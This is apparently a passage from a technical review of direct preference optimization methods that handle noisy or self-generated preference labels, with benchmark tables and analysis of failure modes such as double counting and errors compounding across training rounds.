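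| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Weight fixed at p | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Weights learned from clean labels | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.23 |

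Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate, which nobody would know in practice, but PACMR-DPO still beat both throughout. With 800 prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.03, so several of the smaller gaps in the table could be sampling noise.

The third row weights each pair by p, which is the weight Bayes' rule gives, up to a constant, as ε approaches one half. This one-line rule nearly matched the learned network in three of the six settings and fell clearly behind in two. Much of PACMR-DPO's benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to labels that conflict with the policy, which requires neither translation nor a second network.

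The learned weights also distinguished flipped pairs from unflipped ones less clearly as noise increased. On summaries at a flip rate of 20 per cent, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. At 40 per cent, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On dialogue at 40 per cent, they were almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.50, but the method still beat DPO.

γ-PO shows less evidence of robustness. Sun and colleagues applied it to SimPO on Mistral-7B and averaged three scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, SimPO fell from 26.9 to 23.1 and the γ-PO version from 29.0 to 24.7. The γ-PO version stayed ahead but lost slightly more to the noise, as if its advantage were a general improvement and not a defence against wrong labels.

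RE-PO's own noise experiment tested whether the method's estimated reliability followed the true reliability, as defined by GPT-4o's judgements. Its developers added label flips to copies of UltraFeedback and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The estimates followed the true values closely, both for one simulated annotator and for two with different error rates. This supports the reliability estimates but does not show whether the resulting policy wrote better responses.

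### A policy that has learned the mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that they use the policy to check the same labels it was trained on. Suppose an annotator picked the wrong response and the policy has since been trained to prefer it with probability p = 0.95. With a label error rate of ε = 0.1, Bayes' rule then gives the mistaken label a 99.4 per cent probability of being right.

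The calculation goes wrong because it counts the verdict twice. Bayes' rule requires a p that reflects everything except that verdict, but once the policy has trained on the pair, p already includes it. If the policy memorises every verdict, as Zhang and colleagues' policies did with randomly flipped labels, every w approaches 1. RE-PO's reliabilities then also approach 1, and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Splitting the data and judging each label with a policy trained on the other part would avoid the double counting, but it would require training more than one policy.

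*RE-PO* relies on a good starting model. The paper states that a badly misaligned one could lead the method to assign high confidence to wrong labels, but reports no such failure with the instruction-tuned models it used. This result is only partly reassuring for DPO, where p starts at one half however good the model is. The starting model can help there only by making sensible preferences easier to learn than arbitrary ones. In SimPO and CPO, which have no reference policy, the starting model's existing preferences affect p directly.

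PLC-DPO's main protection is to delay correcting labels. Only 1.9 per cent of the total correction took place in the first fifth of training. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of labels and lengthened the warm-up from 7 to 30 per cent of training, the average win rate rose from 71.0 to 73.6 per cent. A longer warm-up also gives the policy more time to memorise wrong labels, but these runs lasted one epoch, so the policy saw each label at most once.

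They also checked whether the reverse weight identifies the flipped labels. In the 20 per cent experiment, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher reverse weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results were much worse in a separate test that concentrated the flips on hard pairs, where the figure was 29 per cent at a flip rate of 5 per cent, 49 at 20 per cent and 59 at 30 per cent. At the 5 per cent flip rate, PLC-DPO therefore tended to give correct labels a higher reverse weight than wrong ones.

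On clean data, the reverse weight also predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the label; the corresponding figure was 78 per cent. This is outside evidence, but the same reward model judged most of the paper's results, and a policy that reverses labels to match its judge's rankings will tend to score well. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on Vicuna was 61 per cent instead of 77, still the highest of the methods compared.

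γ-PO has a milder safeguard, a penalty that keeps the targets for different pairs close to one another. It limits how much a wrong judgement can matter without making such judgements any rarer.

A policy can be consistently wrong, so passing PACMR-DPO's translation test does not independently confirm its preferences. Qu and colleagues tried the test on a policy trained on unflipped dialogue data. Among pairs that passed the 60 per cent threshold, the policy's preference stayed the same after translation 97.2 per cent of the time, but matched the original label only 75.6 per cent of the time. At least 21.6 per cent of these preferences were therefore both stable and contrary to the label. Some of those labels may be wrong, but where they are right, the policy passes the test by repeating its error. The test can catch little besides preferences that depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

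### Random flips, shared bias and real disagreement

Random flips are the easiest errors to detect, because they contradict the labels on similar pairs. *RE-PO* gives an example from a task that asked for a single number. The response labelled as better gave the right number and then added a long series of made-up exercises, while the other gave the number and a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037.

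Errors that annotators share do not stand out in this way. Suppose most annotators prefer long answers, and the policy has learned to give the longer response a probability of 0.9. If a careful annotator picks the shorter, better response, the policy gives that verdict a probability of p = 0.1, and at a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.5. If all of this annotator's verdicts were like this and p stayed fixed, the next full update would lower their reliability to 0.5 and the one after that to 0.1. Once reliability is below 0.5, w falls below p and the push changes sign, so the policy would start learning to prefer the response the careful annotator rejected. Meanwhile, the estimated reliability of the biased majority would rise towards 1.

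The MultiPref annotators with low estimated reliability could therefore include careless annotators, careful ones in a minority, or both, and the estimates alone cannot distinguish the two groups. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in PLC-DPO, whose margins may be misleading when the policy and its reference share systematic errors. Labels from a reward model raise the same problem, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across similar responses. RE-PO's main benchmark gains came from datasets labelled this way, so those gains are not good evidence that RE-PO works by detecting random mistakes.

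Real disagreement differs from labelling error because no verdict is wrong. If 90 per cent of people prefer y₁, the right label is 0.9. A noise model with ε = 0.1 instead treats those verdicts as unanimous agreement plus the expected number of mistakes, and raises the margin without limit. It converts a 75 to 25 split into a preference of 0.81 instead of 0.75. Disagreement and error produce the same split on a single pair, so collecting more verdicts on that pair can't distinguish them. That requires other information, such as whether the same people change their minds when they judge the pair again.

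PLC-DPO's tie option is meant for pairs where preferences are weak or divided. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO, and RE-PO won 51.6 per cent. Yet a model trained on the unmodified data gave the equal-score pairs an average tie weight of only 0.094, against 0.084 for other pairs, and a reverse weight of 0.194. On MultiPref, the average tie weight rose from 0.081 where annotators were unanimous to 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most called it a tie. These differences are statistically clear but small, so PLC-DPO probably handles ties mainly by combining updates towards each response, which partly cancel.

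## Labelling new response pairs with the policy's own preferences

A policy can also label pairs that nobody has judged. These pairs have no verdict to mix with the policy's implied preference p, and using the current p as the label q leaves the policy unchanged, because the update is proportional to p − q. Ways to get a pseudo-label that differs from p include rounding p to 0 or 1, measuring the margin against an older reference policy, and asking the model in words which response is better.

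### DICE: reusing the DPO reward

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from a model already trained with DPO and train it further on its own rankings. Each round of their method, DICE, has five steps.

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The program scores each response with the implicit reward, β log(π_current/π_previous), where π_previous is the policy from the round before. In the first round, it is the reference policy from the original DPO training.
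3. It subtracts a penalty of α for every character in the response.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, with a hard label. The program then mixes in some pairs from the original dataset.
5. The policy trains on this mixture with DPO, using its own current version as the new reference.

The second step needs the older policy because the implicit reward is zero for every response when a policy is its own reference. But this choice also limits what each round can add. Suppose training used the soft labels σ(h) instead of hard ones, left out the length penalty and fitted the labels exactly. The original DPO policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where r is the reward it has learned. The next round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, giving

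π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

This is the original solution with β halved. After t rounds, β has been divided by t + 1. The policy still prefers the same response in each pair, but more strongly. With hard labels, even the size of each round's change has no fixed limit.

The responses are new in each round. The original pairs may provide little information about the kinds of response that the policy now writes, and Chen and colleagues suggest that training on such responses is one of the main sources of their gains. The table compares the length-controlled win rates of DICE and two alternatives on AlpacaEval 2. One alternative continues DPO on about 10,000 of the original pairs, and the other prompts the model to grade its own responses from 0 to 5.

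| Method | Zephyr-7B, round 1 (%) | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 (%) | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Model grades its own responses | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

The starting models scored 12.7 and 18.2 per cent, so DICE gained 8.0 and 9.4 points over two rounds. On Arena-Hard, with a Mistral model as the judge, DICE raised Zephyr from 10.2 to 18.5 per cent and Llama from 22.3 to 39.1. Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval scores to choose β and the share of original data, which slightly favours DICE on that benchmark. However, the chosen shares also scored best or tied for best on Arena-Hard.

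### What the length penalty and the original data contribute

Without a length penalty, the implicit reward strongly favours long responses. In the first round with Zephyr, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore search for the α that brings this average difference closest to zero. At α = 0.023, the difference was −21 characters. The search only re-ranks responses that the program has already scored, so it requires no extra training runs.

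The next table shows Zephyr's results after one round, with different penalties and shares of original data.

| Original pairs in the mixture | α | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
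| Half | 0.046 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

With neither correction, self-labelling added only 0.6 points to the starting score. Using the penalty alone added another 5.6 points. Doubling the penalty removed most of the benefit because the policy then learned to write very short responses. The rule for choosing α assumes that better responses are no longer than worse ones on average. That is roughly true of UltraFeedback, the source of the original pairs, but might not be for a task that needs detailed answers.

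Once the penalty was in place, original data made little difference in the first round, but it helped Zephyr in the second. Zephyr's best score over two rounds was 20.7 per cent when half the mixture came from original pairs. Without original pairs it was 18.9 per cent, the same as after the first round, so the second round apparently added nothing. Llama did best with only 10 per cent original data, scoring 27.6 per cent, against 26.9 per cent with none.

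Chen and colleagues also found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs from the first round. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4 per cent, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6 per cent. The comparison favours the implicit reward, because the 500 pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built, where the implicit reward had picked each pair as the best and worst of 16 responses. It should be most reliable on such pairs. The result therefore may not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who got better results from an explicit teacher.

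If GPT-4o's judgements are correct, about three in ten of these hard labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues describe the original data as human preferences, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, so the experiment never directly measures agreement with people.

### Asking the model which response is better

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, keep the labels soft. Their method, OSP, gets them from a prompt. The model reads two responses, labelled A and B, and the program converts the scores it gives to the tokens "A" and "B" into a probability q. The policy then trains with the usual cross-entropy, whose push is p − q. (The paper prints the loss without its leading minus sign, but the gradient it gives has the correct sign.)

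The judge is the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy started, and it stays fixed throughout training. A judge probability of 0.6 therefore sets a target margin of 0.4, which does not change as the policy becomes more confident. This makes OSP closer to DP3O, which uses a fixed teacher, than to IDS or POWER-DL. The judge's mistakes also neither grow nor disappear as the policy learns.

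Comparing every pair of responses would be slow, so OSP first compares each response with a blank one and ranks the responses by the result. It then pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. For 21 responses, this takes 21 comparisons for the ranking and 10 for the labels, instead of 210. The resulting pairs include both clear and close preferences, whereas DICE keeps only the most extreme pair.

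Small models are poor judges before they are trained to judge. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, initially agreed with human labels on 45 per cent of dialogue pairs and 52 per cent of summary pairs. Training on instructions built from 2 per cent of the human data raised agreement to 57 and 62 per cent, and using all the data raised it to 70 and 71 per cent.

The table gives scores from two automatic reward models, averaged over four training runs.

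| Method | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.919 | 1.93 |
| DPO | 0.896 | 2.24 |
| IPO | 0.925 | 2.44 |
| RLHF | 0.932 | 2.78 |
| OSP | 0.958 | 2.97 |
| RLHF, 2% of human data | 0.924 | 1.82 |
| OSP, 2% of human data | 0.955 | 3.01 |

DPO and IPO trained only on the original responses, so their lower scores don't show whether soft labels help. Zhai and colleagues tested this separately by keeping the self-generated pairs and replacing the soft labels with hard ones, which made training ineffective. IPO's loss worked better, and soft labels worked best. Rounding the labels also reduced performance in the self-preference test of geometric-averaged DPO.

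Surprisingly, the dialogue policy trained with a judge of 57 per cent accuracy was almost as good as the one trained with a judge of 70 per cent accuracy. The less accurate judge's errors may have cancelled out over many pairs, or the scoring model may have missed a real difference in quality between the policies.

Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed with human labels on 67 per cent of summary pairs without any such instruction. After the model was trained with OSP on 200 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to those of the starting model 95 per cent of the time. But Zhai and colleagues found that the judge favoured longer responses and that OSP's outputs grew longer, so soft labels do not remove the length bias that DICE's penalty addresses.

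### When a model's two judgements disagree

A model trained with DPO can therefore judge a pair in two ways, through its implicit reward and through its answer to a judging prompt. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the two agree. The study trained Mistral-7B by self-rewarding, an existing method in which a model grades its own responses and then trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. On newly generated pairs, the two judgements disagreed 49.5 per cent of the time after the first round, 50.3 after the second and 52.5 after the third.

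The two judgements would disagree this often if either one were random, however accurate the other was. The prompted judge was right only about half the time on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs with known answers.

The disagreement was nearly as high, at 48 to 50 per cent, on pairs the model had just trained on. Zhou and colleagues explain that the implicit reward on these pairs mostly reproduces the training labels, which the previous version of the model had supplied as judge. The new version's judgements therefore differed from the previous version's on about half of the pairs.

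Their remedy, SCIR, has two parts. It runs DPO only on pairs where the two judgements agree, and it recomputes those judgements at every training step. It also adds a loss that makes each judgement more like the other. Let P be the probability that the implicit reward gives to y₁ being better, and Q the probability from the judging prompt. When P is confident, with more than 0.7 on one side, the loss for Q is

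KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)

with a stop-gradient on P. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which Zhou and colleagues add so that the two judgements don't simply settle at one half. When Q is confident, P gets the same kind of loss.

The entropy term does more than that. KL(Q ‖ P) contains −H(Q), so the two entropies cancel and leave

−Q log P − (1 − Q) log(1 − P)

This loss is linear in Q. For P = 0.8, it falls from 1.61 at Q = 0 to 0.22 at Q = 1, with no minimum at Q = 0.8. Minimising it therefore drives Q past P towards certainty, much as entropy minimisation would. If both judgements favour the wrong response, each pushes the other further towards it.

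Training only on agreed pairs works best when the two judgements tend to be wrong on different pairs. If they are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 54 per cent of pairs and are right on 78 per cent of those. If they are always identical, selecting agreed pairs removes nothing. Training the judgements to agree could therefore make their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. On RewardBench this did not happen within three rounds. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR's accuracy on agreed pairs rose each round, while accuracy under ordinary self-rewarding fell.

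Each round used 4,000 pairs, each made of two responses picked at random from four. To make the judge less sensitive to wording and order, SCIR averaged the judge's answers over two prompt templates and both orders of the responses. Over three rounds of SCIR, the base Mistral model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent. Self-rewarding with the prompted judge ended at 10.7 per cent, self-rewarding with the implicit reward at 14.2, and training with Skywork, a strong external reward model, at 15.9.

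Removing parts of SCIR from the third round had smaller effects. In that round, the score rose from 18.5 to 24.9 with the full method, to 22.7 without the consistency loss, and to 22.4 without the changing selection of agreed pairs, so neither part accounts for most of the gain. The scores are also noisy, since Zhou and colleagues report 23.5 and 22.1 per cent for the starting Instruct model in two sets of runs.

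### Correcting pseudo-labels with a few human ones

Agreement within a model cannot reveal a mistake that both judgements share. Pham and colleagues use human labels for this in DeDPO, their method for image diffusion models. They train on N pairs, of which people have judged n, chosen at random. Every pair gets a pseudo-label t, and those judged by people also have a human label y. The loss is

average of ℓ(h, t) over all pairs + average of [ℓ(h, y) − ℓ(h, t)] over human-labelled pairs

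The second average estimates how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss and removes that distortion. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the sum is the same as ordinary training with a corrected label on each human-labelled pair:

q = t + (N/n)(y − t)

In the main experiments, people had judged a quarter of the 5,000 pairs, so N/n = 4. If the pseudo-label is 0 and the human label is 1, the corrected label is 4. If the pseudo-label is 1 and the human label is 0, it is −3. As in robust DPO, such labels make sense only on average. For example, if four similar pairs have a true label of 1 and a pseudo-label of 0, and a person has judged one of them, their corrected labels are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.

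The correction works for any pseudo-labels produced independently of the human labels used in the loss. It can therefore remove a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer responses, which a method that assumes labels are flipped at random cannot do.

Labels from the policy break the independence condition. A policy that has trained on the human-labelled pairs tends to agree with them, so y − t is close to zero on those pairs even if the policy is often wrong elsewhere. Pham and colleagues point out that the correction then disappears. Using half the human labels to train the labeller and half to train the policy would restore independence but leave too few labels for each.

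Using the policy's current p as a soft pseudo-label, with a stop-gradient, would not help either. The push on unjudged pairs would be zero, and on judged pairs it would be

p − q = (N/n)(p − y)

Averaged over all N pairs, this is exactly DPO on the human-labelled pairs alone. The self-training version of DeDPO avoids this reduction by using rounded labels from an earlier iteration. Its confidence threshold drops pairs with predictions near one half but keeps those that are confidently mislabelled.

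The table shows PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, for two versions of Stable Diffusion. CLIP is an image-text matching model, and Qwen is a language model that can also read images.

| Source of pseudo-labels | SD 1.5, uncorrected | SD 1.5, corrected | SDXL, uncorrected | SDXL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |
| CLIP | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
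| Qwen | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |

DPO scored 21.76 and 22.57 with the 1,250 human-labelled pairs alone, and 21.88 and 22.84 with human labels on all 5,000. In both SD 1.5 and SDXL, the correction helped self-training least, as expected given the lack of independence. With Qwen's labels, which matched about 80 per cent of held-out human preferences, the correction made up nearly all of the difference from full human labelling.

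CLIP's labels matched only about 50 per cent. For SDXL, correcting them gave the same score as using the human labels alone, as expected of labels that carry no information. For SD 1.5, correcting them gave a higher score than the human labels alone, so information in the pseudo-labels cannot be the only source of DeDPO's gains.

Uncorrected pseudo-labels also did more harm as their number grew. With about 1,200 human labels and Qwen labelling the rest, DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 extra pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

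The correction should carry over to language models, because its algebra uses only the cross-entropy loss. Some of the self-training procedure would not carry over, because text has no direct equivalent of DeDPO's differently noised copies of an image. Rewording the prompt might work instead.

A bigger difficulty is that a language policy usually writes new responses each round, so human labels collected at the start cover only older responses and may not reveal the errors in the new ones. The simplest solution would be for people to judge a random sample of each round's pairs. But if they judged a tenth of the pairs, corrected labels could reach 10 or −9, and a few disagreements could dominate a batch. Mixing old pairs into DICE's data is a weaker safeguard, because it dilutes the wrong pseudo-labels without estimating or subtracting their bias.

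### How errors grow from round to round

Training on a wrong pseudo-label makes a poor kind of response more probable. In the next round, the policy generates more responses of that kind and may also score them higher. DICE is particularly vulnerable because, from the second round, its reward measures only what the previous round changed. If the first round made a poor kind of response more probable, responses of that kind get a higher reward in the second.

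Picking the best of 16 responses makes the problem worse, because the response with the highest reward is often one whose reward is too high. If the errors in the reward vary as much as true quality, and both follow independent normal distributions, then on average half of that response's apparent lead is error.

DICE's third round undid most of its progress. The table shows this alongside the results for self-rewarding and SCIR, which both started from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

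| Method and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE on Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate (%) | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| DICE on Llama-3-8B, raw win rate (%) | 15.5 | 25.8 | 31.0 | 26.2 |
| Self-rewarding, length-controlled win rate (%) | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| Self-rewarding, raw win rate (%) | 16.1 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Self-rewarding, average length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
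| SCIR, length-controlled win rate (%) | 22.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| SCIR, raw win rate (%) | 17.6 | 29.8 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| SCIR, average length (characters) | 1,576 | 2,122 | 2,004 | 2,161 |

Under self-rewarding, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-controlled rate fell after the first round. Responses became 85 per cent longer, and the judge's preference for longer responses hid the decline. Longer responses alone do not prove failure, since SCIR's also grew longer while its length-controlled rate improved. In DICE's third round both win rates fell, so length cannot fully explain that decline. Zephyr showed the same pattern, with its length-controlled win rate dropping from 20.7 to 14.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

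Collecting more judgements from the same model does not necessarily correct a wrong label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, study a different kind of self-label, in which a model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40 per cent of the time, a single sample is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 33 samples about 88 per cent, and the majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Extra samples only identify the model's usual answer more reliably. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the declines they saw during training to repeatedly reinforcing wrong majorities. Preference labels differ from majority votes, but sampling more responses or averaging more judging prompts would likewise leave a consistent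 bias in place.

Detecting such a bias requires judgements from outside the model. RewardBench provides some when accuracy is measured by round, but its pairs are fixed, so it can miss errors on responses that the policy has only recently begun to generate. Chen and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o used the policy's own responses, but only from the first round, before the errors could build up.

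A more direct test would be to have people judge a random sample of new pairs in each round and record how often the pseudo-labels agree with their judgements. With 500 judgements per round, a fall in agreement from 70 to 60 per cent would be more than three times its standard error. With 100, it would be about one and a half times, which is easy to mistake for chance. These pairs would have to stay out of training. If they were also used for DeDPO's correction, the policy would learn their labels, and its agreement with them would no longer show how accurate it was on other pairs.
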